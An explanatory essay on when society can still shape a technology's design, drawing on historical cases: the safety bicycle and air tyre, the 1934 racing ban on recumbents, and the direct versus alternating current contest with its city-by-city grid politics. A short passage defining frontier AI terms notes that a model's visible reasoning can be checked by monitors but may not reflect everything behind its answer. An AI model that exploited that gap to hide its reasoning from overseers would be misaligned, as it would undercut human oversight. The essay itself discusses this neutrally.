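# How much influence society has over a technology before its design settles: bicycles, electricity grids, nuclear reactors and frontier AI

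## What does it mean for a design to be open or closed?

A new technology usually exists in several rival designs before one becomes the standard. While the designs compete, buyers, manufacturers, courts, governments and even people who oppose the technology can affect the outcome. After one becomes the standard, the same people can often change only details. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied this narrowing since the 1980s, and their work is relevant to any technology whose design people may still want to influence, including the most capable AI systems.

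The design of the air-filled bicycle tyre went from open to closed in about a decade. Around 1890 engineers and riders disagreed about what the tyre was. Some saw it as a cure for the shaking that small wheels gave on rough roads, others as a way to go faster, and others as an ugly accessory that would make bicycles slide sideways in mud. One reviewer of the Stanley Exhibition, an annual cycle show, thought its looks alone would keep it out of general use. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) date the end of this disagreement to about 1898. From then on, people understood without being told that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

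Most of the terms for describing such a change come from the same paper. A *relevant social group* is a set of people who see the same meaning and the same problems in a device. They may belong to one organisation or to none, and they need not use the device. The villagers who pushed sticks into the wheels of passing cyclists, for example, were a relevant social group. *Interpretive flexibility* is the state in which groups still disagree about what a device is for and what is wrong with it. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* labels the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s an "Unsafe machine" to women, whose skirts caught in it, and a "Macho machine" to the athletic young men who rode it. Pinch and Bijker apply the idea to differences in design as well as opinion, because a maker who sets out to solve one group's problem builds a different machine from a maker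 who sets out to solve another's.

*Closure* is the end of that disagreement, after which people take one design for granted, as they did with the safety bicycle after 1898. According to Pinch and Bijker, closure requires only that the relevant groups see the original problem as solved, so it can happen while a real danger remains. It also happens by degrees. Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, uses "stabilization" for growing acceptance within one group and "closure" for the settlement between groups, and adds that people rarely reopen the question afterwards. According to Johnson, in *Social Construction of Technology*, designers keep tinkering after closure, but within the framework that the groups have accepted.

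### Agreement, cost and interests

Closure concerns what people think about a design, which is separate from how much it would cost them to change it. Economists use the term *lock-in* when a small change in costs or incentives can no longer move adopters to a rival design. The usual example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and no railway company today could sensibly abandon it alone.

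The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in a survey of such cases, explains how the gauge remained in use long after the last of the original equipment was scrapped. Wheels must fit the track, and a railway almost never replaces all its track and rolling stock at once, so it replaces each worn-out part with one that fits the rest. The gauge also benefited from *increasing returns*, where a design becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, whether through learning, scale or compatibility. A new railway that copied its neighbours' gauge could run trains straight onto their lines, so every mile of track in one gauge gave the next company a further reason to choose it. Early accidents, such as one engineer's habits, can therefore decide the outcome for everyone who comes later.

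The word "small" in the definition of lock-in matters because a large enough push may still work. *Understanding Carbon lock-in*, Unruh's paper on economies built around fossil fuels, therefore treats lock-in as persistent but not permanent.

The historian Thomas Hughes added a further source of resistance to change, *technological momentum*, which a large system gains from its equipment, skills, firms and laws. *Technological Momentum* (Hughes, 1994) gives the example of the Electric Bond and Share Company, an American holding company that controlled many electricity utilities. By the 1920s it rivalled a large railroad in invested capital and in its influence on governments, and many engineers, professional societies and engineering schools had staked their incomes and knowledge on its growth. Hughes offered the idea as a middle position between writers who held that technology drives society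 and Pinch and Bijker, who held that social groups determine technology. Hughes thought each side was right about a different stage, because society shapes a system more when it is young and the system shapes society more as it matures.

These conditions often occur together, but not always. The railway gauge is a case of lock-in without agreement. Puffert reports that most engineering opinion has favoured broader gauges, and that in the late nineteenth century an important minority wanted narrower ones. Engineers never agreed on which gauge was best, but they built to the standard gauge anyway because the neighbouring line used it.

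A technology can also have momentum without agreement about its purpose. During the First World War the United States government began a hydroelectric dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power the manufacture of nitrogen compounds. The war ended before the nitrogen plants were complete, leaving the government with a very large dam and no settled use for it, which Hughes calls a solution looking for a problem. Henry Ford proposed an industrial complex stretching 75 miles along the river, but a coalition of public-power advocates and private interests blocked the plan. People disagreed about what the dam was for for well over a decade, though hardly anyone could ignore it. In 1933 it became the first piece of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a programme of power, flood control and regional development.

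The bicycle is nearly the opposite case, because its design closed with little lock-in. A rider who wanted a different machine could buy one when the old one wore out, and it could use the same roads. This is an inference from how bicycles work, not a finding of Pinch and Bijker's. A change of design would have cost manufacturers with specialised tools more than it cost riders.

Each condition calls for a different kind of effort. Overcoming closure requires persuading people that a forgotten problem is still a problem. Persuasion does little against lock-in because, as the engineers' views on gauge suggest, everyone may already agree and still wait for everyone else to move. Coordination or money helps there. Momentum comes from livelihoods and institutions, and Hughes thought that a system with a great deal of it would change course only when several of its parts came under pressure at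 once.

### Direction, safeguard and veto

A design's *social actors* are the users, protesters, workers, firms, courts, regulators, armed forces and states that can affect it. Their *leverage* is how much a given amount of effort changes the resulting design. Even a powerful government has low leverage if it spends billions to obtain a small modification.

An actor may have leverage over *direction*, meaning which design wins. For example, engineers and scientists in the wartime Manhattan Project disagreed about how to cool the reactors that would make plutonium. According to Hughes (1991) in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, DuPont's engineers generally preferred a gas, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and another physicist, Eugene Wigner, recommended water. The project adopted water.

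An actor may instead keep the winning design and add protection to it, which is called a *safeguard*. American cars became smaller, cleaner and more economical after 1970, but these changes did not replace the petrol car. The oil embargo of 1973 led buyers to choose compact imports, which put pressure on Detroit, and environmentalists helped win laws on pollution and fuel use that the manufacturers had opposed. When campaigners in the Los Angeles region later pressed for more far-reaching measures, refiners, manufacturers, trade unions and motorists joined together to resist them. A safeguard may be a *retrofit*, a change made to a design already in use, such as a filter on the chimney of a working power station, or it may be introduced only with the next model.

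A *veto* stops a project altogether, but even a powerful one can leave its holder with no say in what comes next. Anxious small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years, according to *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with Hughes. In doing so, they neither stopped electricity for good nor chose a different way of lighting their towns.

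A group can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another at the same time. In the 1970s, American environmentalists had real influence over exhaust fumes but very little over whether the country would travel by car. The question of whether the public "had influence" over the car therefore has no single answer, and much of the disagreement about whether societies can steer technology may come from people having different kinds of influence in mind.

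### How to judge leverage from history

The most informative method is to compare places that faced the same technology and chose differently, as Hughes did for electric power. Early in the twentieth century Chicago had one consolidated supply system, while greater London had 65 separate utilities working at ten different frequencies. Hughes traced the difference to the law. Parliament had regulated electricity supply since 1882 in ways that protected the authority of parishes, vestries and counties, which could neither supervise nor buy a system that spread beyond their borders. The comparison is persuasive because Hughes first ruled out a technical explanation. British physics was strong, British universities taught electrical engineering at the same level as American and German ones, and the small London stations were well designed, with equipment that engineers could and did import. *Thomas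 Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his book *Networks of Power*, describes Berlin as well, which is a useful third case. It had a few large central stations, as Chicago did, under quite different institutions, so consolidation did not depend on specifically American politics.

Comparisons between cities are limited because cities differ in more than their laws, and they copy one another, so they are not independent trials. No comparison is possible if one design won everywhere.

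It then helps to date the last moment when people seriously considered a rival design. "Seriously" has to mean that somebody able to build the rival was still deciding whether to, because losing designs can stay on sale long after they have lost. In 1896, manufacturers were still marketing bicycles with sprung frames, the main alternative to air tyres for reducing vibration, although by Pinch and Bijker's account the air tyre was already well established. A catalogue from that year would give the false impression that the contest was still open. A mature system can also come back into dispute, so the last serious moment may not be final. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting argue in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that large technical systems go on to the phases named in the title after they have gained momentum.

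To find out who had a choice about a design, and not only when, one has to ask who took part in the decision and on what terms. Critics of Pinch and Bijker have long complained that their approach, with its attention to meanings, neglects class, institutions and money. Prell ran into this problem when she interviewed 37 people who had taken part in Connected Kids, an online information system about youth services in Troy, New York. A city official had brought the problem to two university professors, and local organisations were to help with the design. But the professors led the project and, with a colleague, won a $900,000 grant for it. Prell concluded that access to such resources did much to set the project's course. A list of participants would not have shown this, because someone can attend every meeting without having any leverage.

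All of these methods share a weakness. To say that an actor changed a design is to say that the design would have been different without that actor, and nobody can observe that alternative history. This causes trouble even in a small and well-documented case like the dispute over the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, and that it then shut out a better layout, the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the experiments in favour of Dvorak were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at two to six percent at most. Puffert points out that the early history depends instead on how much typing instruction came from the manufacturers and how much from outside schools, which neither side settled.

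That quarrel leaves open whether the losing design would have been better and whether it could have won. Only the second question bears on leverage, and it is usually harder to answer. For example, *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* asserts that electricity supply could have developed on direct current instead of alternating current, given suitable breakthroughs. That may be true, but nobody made those breakthroughs, so the claim deserves less confidence than the observed difference between London and Chicago. In general, a claim of leverage is strongest where places diverged, and weaker where it rests only on dates and lists of participants, which show that somebody had an opportunity but not what would have come of it.

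### The AI terms

An AI *model* is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers set these numbers through *training* rather than by hand. During training, computers run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, and on practice tasks, and adjust the weights little by little to improve the results. Developers therefore shape a model mostly by deciding what to train it on and what to reward, and they cannot look up a line of code responsible for a given behaviour.

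A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one. *Frontier AI* refers to these models collectively. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's software, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

*Visible reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, is the series of written steps a model produces before it answers. A person or a monitoring program can check these steps for signs of error or misconduct, but they may not include everything that led to the answer. A model has *open weights* if its developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall copies of the published weights, so safeguards developed later apply only where users choose to install them.

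Visible reasoning is a *safety-relevant feature*, meaning a property of an AI system, or of the hardware and rules around it, that affects whether people can understand, correct or contain the system. Such features can be open or closed separately from the rest of the design. Developers may agree on how to build a model and still disagree about whether its reasoning should stay readable, much as cyclists could agree on two wheels and a chain while still arguing about the tyres.

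## How did the bicycle's design settle, and whose objections counted?

In the late 1870s, the usual bicycle had a very large front wheel, a small rear wheel, and pedals fixed directly to the front axle. People began calling it the "Ordinary" only in the later 1880s, when they needed a word to tell it apart from its new rivals, according to Ritchie's *Bicycle Racing and Recreation*, a thesis on the sport's early history.

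The wheel was large because the pedals turned it directly, without gears, so each turn of the pedals moved the machine forward by the wheel's circumference. A 56-inch wheel covered about 14.7 feet per turn, or ten miles an hour at 60 turns a minute. Since riders could pedal only so fast, going faster required a bigger wheel, and the length of the rider's legs limited its size.

The same arrangement put the rider high and almost directly over the centre of the wheel. If the wheel hit a brick or large stone, it stopped and the rider usually went over the handlebar. Pinch and Bijker quote a former enthusiast who admitted that only "comparatively young and athletic men" could manage such a machine.

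### What each group wanted changed

The young men themselves wanted little changed. They were clerks, schoolmasters, university dons and other professional men who rode for sport, partly because it took nerve. They wanted more speed, so makers built larger front wheels. One of the last machines in this line, the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, had a 56-inch wheel.

Older men were mostly worried about falling. Women faced the same danger, and also had to consider their skirts and what people would think. A magazine advice column of 1885 assured a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way of reaching church on a Sunday. Custom allowed women to ride the tricycle, which sold well in the first half of the 1880s. A machine that only athletic young men could ride had a limited market, and manufacturers could see from the tricycle's sales that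 other people would pay to cycle.

Opponents of cycling threw stones at riders and caps into the machinery. The Reverend L. Meadows White, who toured by cycle, reported that this happened especially in villages just after school had closed. These opponents objected to cyclists being on their roads, and no feature of the design that eventually prevailed addressed that objection.

Engineers tried several ways of making the machine safer. The Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879 kept the large wheel in front but changed the rider's position. Designs of this kind lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or sloped the front fork. The Star put the small wheel in front and the large one behind. The "geared-up ordinaries", which Ritchie dates to roughly 1882–1890, used gearing to make a smaller front wheel turn more than once for each turn of the pedals.

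Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 drove the rear wheel through a chain. The Science Museum Group's *Lawson 'Bicyclette', 1879* describes an example that weighs 46 kilograms and has a front wheel of 1,020 millimetres and a rear wheel of 640. If the chain turns the rear wheel 2.2 times for each turn of the pedals, the bicycle travels as far per turn as one with a directly pedalled 56-inch wheel. Speed therefore no longer depended on a high wheel, and in principle cautious riders could have a low seat without the young men having to ride more slowly.

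Hardly anyone bought the Bicyclette. Pinch and Bijker emphasize this failure because later histories presented a direct progression from the high-wheeler through the Bicyclette to the modern bicycle and treated the other designs as curiosities, even though some of those designs were selling in the 1880s. Rear-driven bicycles caught on only from the middle of that decade, with the Rover, made by Starley and Sutton. The four features of the safety bicycle came together over nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898.

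### How the air tyre won

Low wheels shook the rider more, because a small wheel drops further into every rut. By about 1890 nearly every exhibitor of low-wheeled bicycles at the Stanley show offered a device to reduce vibration, usually springs in the frame, the saddle or the steering bar.

The air tyre was at first another such device. In Belfast, John Boyd Dunlop made tubes of canvas and liquid rubber, tried them on his son's tricycle and patented the idea in 1888. Speed was not yet the main aim, and an early description recommended the tyre for light vehicles on rough roads, such as velocipedes, invalid chairs and ambulances.

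Many engineers disliked the air-filled tyre. Besides the complaints about looks and side-slip, the reviewer of the Stanley show expected riders to have great trouble keeping the tyres inflated, though he conceded that he had never tried them and was judging from theory. Sporting riders were indifferent because their big wheels rolled over small ruts, so they did not have the problem the tyre was meant to solve.

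Then riders began to win races on air tyres. Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre* records that Willie Hume, captain of the Belfast Cruisers Cycling Club, was one of the first to buy a bicycle with them. On 18 May 1889 Hume won all four cycling events at the Queen's College sports in Belfast, and soon afterwards he won all but one at a meeting in Liverpool. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy, riding on air tyres, won every national championship for safety bicycles. According to Pinch and Bijker, spectators laughed when the tyre first appeared on the track, but race officials were soon giving riders of high-wheelers a head start against it.

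Pinch and Bijker call this *closure by redefinition of the problem*. The tyre had not won general acceptance as a way to reduce vibration, but it succeeded as a way to go faster, which the most influential riders cared about. Riders who wanted comfort got it anyway. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, summarises the episode in the same way: speed won over the sport cyclists, and the argument about vibration was dropped.

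An objection can disappear in this process without anyone answering it. The engineers who worried about side-slip on muddy roads may well have been right, but their objection stopped mattering because people would accept some slipping from a tyre that won races.

The other mechanism is *rhetorical closure*, which means declaring the problem solved. An advertisement for the Facile, for example, promised riders almost complete safety, although they still sat fairly high and well forward, which engineers knew was risky. For people with a complaint about a design, redefining the problem at least changes the machine, even if for somebody else's reasons, whereas a successful advertisement can end the complaint without making the machine safer. The Facile advertisement settled little, since rival makers went on building lower and safer machines for another decade.

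### Did women and older riders change the design?

The low wheel solved a problem for women and older men, but that does not mean they were the reason it was adopted. The reason might have been racing or ordinary sales.

The dates suggest that society had some influence on the design. Engineers were building lower machines in 1878 and 1879, ten years before Hume raced on air tyres, and the sportsmen had not asked for them. Pinch and Bijker say that producers expected women to become customers. The reviewer of the Stanley show in 1890 noticed many safety bicycles "adapted for the use of ladies" and concluded from them that cycling was becoming popular with women. The national championships included safety bicycles from 1889, the year before Mecredy's sweep. The low bicycle was therefore already well established when air tyres began to win races. Those wins explain why the air tyre was adopted,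 and perhaps why the sportsmen gave up their high wheels, but not why the low bicycle succeeded.

Herlihy's *Bicycle*, however, describes women taking up the low-wheeled machine in vast numbers in the 1890s, when its main features were already in place. One feminist at the time observed that bicycle riding demanded "a radical change in costume", so women were altering their clothes to suit the bicycle at least as much as makers were altering the bicycle to suit them. Makers did produce versions for women, such as Humber's Open Front model of 1896, but these were adaptations of a design that had already settled.

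Racing is also hard to separate from the market. Ritchie treats racing, recreation and everyday use as three modes of cycling, each with its own demands on the machine, and describes the sport as an early case of manufacturers using competition to sell products to the public. A win on the track was partly an advertisement, and a maker who entered a race may have been thinking of customers who would read about it later, such as middle-aged doctors.

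Most likely, women and older riders had a good deal of influence over which designs engineers tried, while racing and sales decided which ones lasted. It is less clear whether to call that leverage, because nothing in Pinch and Bijker's account suggests that women campaigned for a low bicycle. Makers guessed that women would buy one. This is real influence, but only people with money to spend have it, and only once a manufacturer has noticed them.

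The claim also lacks the best possible evidence, a country where women had less say and the high-wheeler survived. The safety bicycle won in Britain, France and the United States alike. Geared chain drive was a very good idea, and it might have won even if only young men had bought bicycles.

### The dispute over the facts

Cycling historians have objected that Pinch and Bijker got the story itself wrong. Nick Clayton, editor of the Veteran-Cycle Club's journal *The Boneshaker*, brought a paper, *Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum*, to a conference in 1999. In the published proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie called the paper's exposure of Bijker's errors devastatingly detailed and said they looked forward to a response.

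Clayton's main complaint, published in the journal *Technology and Culture* in 2002, was that Bijker and Pinch had relied on poor secondary histories and repeated their mistakes. The two sociologists replied in the same journal that the bicycle served to illustrate a way of studying technology, and that correcting the details did not undermine the method. Their 1984 description of the model's function as "primarily heuristic", a guide to what to look for, gives this reply some support.

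The answer is a reasonable defence of the method. Ritchie, one of the editors who praised the attack, still adopts a social-constructionist approach in the thesis, which thanks Clayton as a tireless reader of the text. But the answer does not help anyone who wants to use the bicycle as evidence about who influenced a design, because that evidence depends on the details. If the sportsmen never laughed at the air tyre, for instance, they did not need converting, and the best-known example of closure by redefinition lacks its middle step.

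Other sources support some parts of this story better than others. The Bicyclette survives in a museum, dated 1879. Cycling historians record the race wins of 1889 and 1890, the variety of designs in the 1880s and the importance of racing to manufacturers. There is less support for claims about why riders accepted the tyre, how widespread the mockery was, and when each group considered the matter closed. The Stanley reviewer was still predicting that the tyre would fail around 1890, apparently after Hume had won in Belfast, so the races did not end the engineers' objections at once.

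### Groups that makers could ignore

Other critics accept the facts but object more generally that some people are missing from the account. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, argue that the social construction approach has concentrated on what groups do and explained little about how social structures shape a design. They say it tends to treat the groups as roughly equal and all present while the design takes shape, when in practice some have far more power than others and some are never included. The political theorist Langdon Winner had made a similar point in 1993, asking about people who have no say in a technology but will have to live with the results.

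The sociologist Stewart Russell had already raised the matter in 1986. In a passage quoted in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?*, a page of scholars' reading notes, Russell wants research to help open technological development "to sections of society denied access to it". Just listing the groups would not do that. According to STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, Pinch and Bijker replied that their relevant groups include people who reject a device or suffer from it, as well as its users. Bijker later added the idea of a *technological frame*, the shared goals, theories, skills and habits that guide how a group thinks about a device. Prell presents it as Bijker's answer to the charge of neglecting class, institutions and money.

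The reply to Russell is correct about the definition, but the way researchers find the groups is a problem. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* tells them to look for people who mention the device in the same way, so they will miss people who left no record of mentioning it. The villagers who attacked cyclists are in the 1984 paper only because a cyclist they attacked wrote a book. The villagers' own reasons are missing, and they may have had decent ones, such as frightened horses or children nearly run over.

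Disabled riders are also usually left out of the bicycle story, which tends to cover producers, athletic young men, women, older riders and opponents. Hand-powered cycles and other adapted machines existed in the nineteenth century, and disabled people, their families and mechanics worked on them together. Invalid chairs were among the first vehicles the air tyre was recommended for.

An objection to the bicycle's design counted when a manufacturer could make money by meeting it. This was true of the objections from women and older men. The villagers were not potential customers, and with stones and sticks they could obstruct cycling only locally and for a short time. This finding comes from one consumer product with many competing makers, so it gives little reason to expect that buyers would have the same influence over a technology they do not choose for themselves.

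### Reclining bicycles and the racing rule of 1934

Racing helped the air tyre because the organisers let it race. Forty years later they treated another fast design differently.

A recumbent is a bicycle on which the rider leans back in a seat with the legs stretched forward. Hadland and Lessing, in *A Complete Illustrated History of the Recumbent Bicycle*, trace geared versions to the 1890s, when Charles Challand, a professor in Geneva, built one and named it the Normal Bicycle. For decades inventors offered recumbents mainly for comfort, and reviewers mostly made fun of them. The French manufacturer Charles Mochet wanted speed instead. In autumn 1932 Mochet asked the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), which governs cycle racing, whether a new recumbent called the Vélo-Vélocar complied with its regulations, and the UCI said it did.

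The next summer Francis Faure, a second-rate rider, broke the hour record on the recumbent, along with every record from 5 to 50 kilometres that Hadland and Lessing list. In February 1934 the UCI set up a committee to define a bicycle. Its definition, published on 1 April, required the pedal axle to be no more than 10 centimetres ahead of the saddle's nose, which no recumbent could satisfy. Faure's hour record went into a separate category for special machines, where people forgot it, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, an American radio series.

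This is closure by rule, which neither of Pinch and Bijker's mechanisms quite describes. The UCI controlled the races in which riders could show that a new design was faster, and a clause about 10 centimetres was enough to exclude the recumbent. Nobody had to believe that it was slow or that its problems were insoluble. A. C. Davison argued in the magazine *Cycling* that same week that the public were the final judges and would call the machine a bicycle if it proved faster, but the public had little chance to see that proved.

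It is uncertain how much the rule mattered. BikeRadar's *7 times the UCI banned cycling tech* blames it for holding back recumbents for 40 years. But recumbents had been on sale for almost 40 years before the ban without displacing anything, and several makers introduced new ones in the two years after it. Mochet's firm kept making Vélo-Vélocars until 1940, producing about 400 in total, before the war interrupted work on recumbents. In the 1950s Paul Rinkowski proposed that the East German state mass-produce a recumbent. Racing publicity should have counted for less there, but officials refused because they did not think the public would accept the design. By then people's idea of what a bicycle looked like may have been a bigger obstacle than the rule.

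The recumbent's revival came through a different contest, the speed championship of the International Human Powered Vehicle Association, which accepted designs that the UCI did not. Eight recumbents entered the first championship in 1975, and dozens more raced over the next five years. The Avatar 1000, a recumbent, went on sale in 1978. Recumbents have remained a minority taste, so the new contest did not overcome the diamond frame's long head start.

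### The mountain bike

The mountain bike did much better, and it began with users who altered a finished product, as rural owners had done with cars. In the 1970s riders in northern California rebuilt old bicycles with fat tyres to race down mountain tracks, and some of them started businesses making new ones. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, applied Pinch and Bijker's method to what followed and found that the design did not settle as the safety bicycle had. Makers kept bringing out new frames, materials and components, and profited from the constant change. Rosen linked this to a wider economic shift towards flexible production and fast-changing consumer tastes, the kind of background critics had accused the method of leaving out.

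Despite this variety, the typical mountain bike Rosen wrote about still had two low wheels of equal size, a chain to the rear one, air tyres and a frame that a mechanic of 1898 would have recognised. Riders complained that air tyres alone were not enough on a rocky hillside, a problem the earlier design had left unsolved. Manufacturers kept the air tyres and added sprung forks, then sprung frames. Similar devices had lost to the air tyre in the 1890s.

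## What could people outside the electricity companies change in the grid?

A household that wanted electric light in the 1880s had to take whatever current the nearest company supplied, whereas a cyclist who disliked the high-wheeler could buy a different machine from another maker. People outside the industry therefore had to influence the grid's design through town councils, legislatures and courts, or as customers the companies needed to keep.

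Outsiders had more influence over some choices than others because the main choices were settled at different times. In the United States, alternating current had become the standard for long-distance transmission by about 1896, but who would own the power stations and how large an area each would serve stayed undecided for another decade or more. Frequency attracted the least attention, and a utility could settle it just by buying its first large generators.

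### Direct or alternating current

Thomas Edison opened a central power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows in only one direction, at 110 volts. According to Millard's *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, Edison chose this voltage because higher voltages made shocks more dangerous and the lamps less steady. But sending current more than a mile at 110 volts took so much copper that it was unprofitable, so the station could not supply people uptown who were asking for electric light.

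Higher voltage solves this problem. The power a wire carries is the voltage multiplied by the current, while the power it loses as heat grows with the square of the current. At 1,000 volts, a wire needs only about a ninth of the current to deliver the same power as at 110 volts, so it can be made with about one eighty-third of the copper without losing more power.

But nobody wanted 1,000 volts in a house, and there was no cheap way to lower the voltage of direct current at the door. A transformer could lower the voltage of alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. It has two coils of wire placed close together. The changing current in one coil induces a current in the other, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of their voltages. George Westinghouse, who had made a fortune from railway brakes, used transformers to send current at 1,000 volts and deliver it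 at 110. His company's first installation was in Buffalo in 1886. Over the next two years the price of copper doubled, which made thin wires even more attractive.

Westinghouse sought customers in towns whose houses stood too far apart for Edison's system, and often offered to build stations below cost. In 1888 the Edison company lost contracts for Denver and Minneapolis. The historian Carlson (2019) recounts in *Edison and Tesla's cutthroat 'Current War' ushered in the electric age* that Francis Hastings, a manager at the company, responded by attacking the safety of alternating current and encouraging newspapers to report the deaths of linemen on high-voltage wires. Harold Brown, an engineer with a grudge against Westinghouse, electrocuted stray dogs in front of reporters at Edison's laboratory. He also convinced reformers in New York State that electrocution was kinder than hanging, and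 secretly bought a second-hand Westinghouse generator, which the state used to execute William Kemmler in 1890. Millard describes Edison as more active in the campaign than Carlson does, but in both accounts it came from a company that was losing sales.

The danger was still real. On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, died in a tangle of overhead wires in Manhattan as a large crowd watched. State law had required companies to bury their wires since 1884, but they had been slow to comply. After Feeks's death the city sent out crews to cut down lines it considered unsafe.

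### Did public alarm change the direction?

The rule that companies bury their wires was a safeguard. It added to the cost of a high-voltage system, but companies could bury both alternating-current and direct-current cables, so it did not determine which current they used.

A legal limit on voltage might have changed the grid. Edison's representatives lobbied several state legislatures for a maximum of 300 volts, and Carlson reports that they came very close to succeeding in Virginia and Ohio. Edison already had a three-wire system that sent power at 220 volts. A 1,000-volt line needs about a twentieth as much copper as that system, while a 300-volt line needs more than half as much. The limit would have left alternating current legal but removed most of its advantage.

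Historians can fairly say that public alarm in the United States changed the grid's safeguards but not its direction, though the outcome was less certain than this suggests. Laws in two states would not have stopped Westinghouse in the others, but other legislatures could have copied them.

Millard finds that fear of shocks also led to strict rules, which slowed the spread of alternating current in North America and temporarily halted it in Britain. As a result, British towns went on installing direct current for longer.

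The legal route closed partly because of a merger. In 1892 Edison's companies became part of General Electric, which soon began making alternating-current equipment. After that, the leading manufacturer had no reason to pay for a campaign against alternating current. Frightened citizens had come close to affecting the grid's direction only while a powerful company supported the same goal, and they had no control over when that support ended.

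### The rotary converter

The hydroelectric project at Niagara Falls adopted alternating current in the mid-1890s, and many engineers expected direct current to disappear within a decade. But sales of both kinds of current grew quickly after 1900. Direct-current motors started better under a heavy load and allowed finer control of speed, which tramways and lifts needed. Tramways were also the most profitable part of the electricity business in the 1890s. Niagara's largest customers converted its alternating current into direct current for tramways and city power.

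The rotary converter, a motor and generator combined in one spinning machine, made this possible. Alternating current entered through smooth metal rings on the shaft, and direct current left through a commutator, a ring cut into segments. The converter is a standard example of a *gateway technology*, a device that lets incompatible systems work together.

Before the converter, a company with direct-current mains and customers across a city centre had to scrap its equipment or do without cheap power from distant stations. The converter let it shut down its old generators, turn the building into a substation and keep supplying its customers' existing lamps and motors.

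The converter kept direct-current equipment in use, but it also helped alternating current expand and displace direct current. Each old district that connected through a converter became a customer of a large alternating-current station, and the next station could be larger. The economists David and Bunn (1991) make this argument about the United States between 1890 and 1910 in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, the French version of a 1988 paper.

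Direct current took much longer to displace at the customer's end. According to Millard, systems that generated alternating current and delivered direct current to city centres were dominant in the early twentieth century. In Manhattan, the utility Consolidated Edison went on supplying direct current to customers such as the owners of old lift motors. *Edison's Final Revenge* (Schneider, 2008) reports that it stopped only in November 2007, 125 years after Pearl Street opened.

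Tramway companies and building owners kept direct current in use without campaigning for it. Utilities wanted their business, and their motors would have been expensive to replace, so they had considerable influence over the type of current supplied to their own premises. They had no influence over how power was transmitted across the country.

### City boundaries and the size of the system

An electricity company had to run its wires under or over public streets, so it needed permission from whoever controlled the streets. This gave local politicians leverage they never had over the bicycle.

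They used it differently in each city. *Networks of power* (Hughes, 1983) sums up the comparison in its chapter titles, which describe Berlin as "the coordination of technology and politics", Chicago as "the dominance of technology" and London as "the primacy of politics". In Berlin a private company supplied the power under a contract with the city, which took a share of the revenue and eventually bought the business. London had 65 utilities protected by parish and county boundaries.

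One London project shows what those boundaries prevented. In 1888 the engineer Sebastian Ferranti began a station at Deptford, outside the centre, to supply a million lamps at 10,000 volts. It was the largest station anyone had attempted, and it needed to sell to most of London. The local authorities kept their own small stations, and Millard concludes that the scheme failed because they stayed independent. Their supply was expensive and inefficient, but they controlled it and were content with it.

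For decades, these councils could veto large power stations. They gradually lost the veto after 1926, when Parliament created a central board to build a national transmission grid.

Politics seems at first to have had little influence on Chicago's grid. When Samuel Insull, a former assistant of Edison's, took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892, the city had 20 competing electricity firms. By 1907 he had combined them into a near-monopoly that used large steam turbines and alternating current. In *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, Hirsh and Sovacool describe how larger equipment lowered the cost of each unit. A wider steam pipe carries far more steam for a little extra metal, and one big turbine needs fewer staff than two small ones.

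### Central stations against private plants

Insull's kind of company was only one of several that were doing well at the time. Many factories and apartment buildings had their own generators, called isolated plants, and some sold spare current to the neighbours. *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, a 1999 draft by the sociologists Patrick McGuire and Mark Granovetter, reports that isolated and neighbourhood systems supplied 50 percent of American electricity in 1889 and 58.5 percent in 1907. The exact shares are uncertain, because the draft also credits railways with 47 percent of all current in 1902, when the isolated share was 58 percent, so some plants must be counted in both totals. Still, the figures show private plants keeping their share of the supply over 18 years, so the industry had not yet settled on central stations.

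City-owned utilities were growing too. Voters were angry about high prices, poor service and disregard for safety, and more than 230 towns set up their own systems. By 1907 cities owned 27 percent of the plants that served the public, although those plants made only 8 percent of the sales.

According to McGuire and Granovetter, some of the private companies fought back by bribing city officials, persuading General Electric not to sell equipment to cities, or getting bankers to refuse cities loans. The companies also disagreed among themselves. Henry Doherty, who wanted to serve only the most profitable customers, wrestled one of Insull's allies for the chalkboard at an industry convention in 1902.

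In 1898 Insull responded to city ownership by proposing that state commissions oversee private utilities, which in return would get long franchises and a guaranteed rate of return. Few executives were convinced at first, and in 1905 only Massachusetts had a commission, with advisory powers. From 1905 to 1907 the National Civic Federation, which brought together business leaders, union officials and public figures, studied public and private ownership. McGuire and Granovetter argue from the participants' private papers that utility leaders used their money and social connections to steer this study towards the result they wanted. Between about 1907 and 1915 the American industry settled into its lasting form of large private stations under state regulation.

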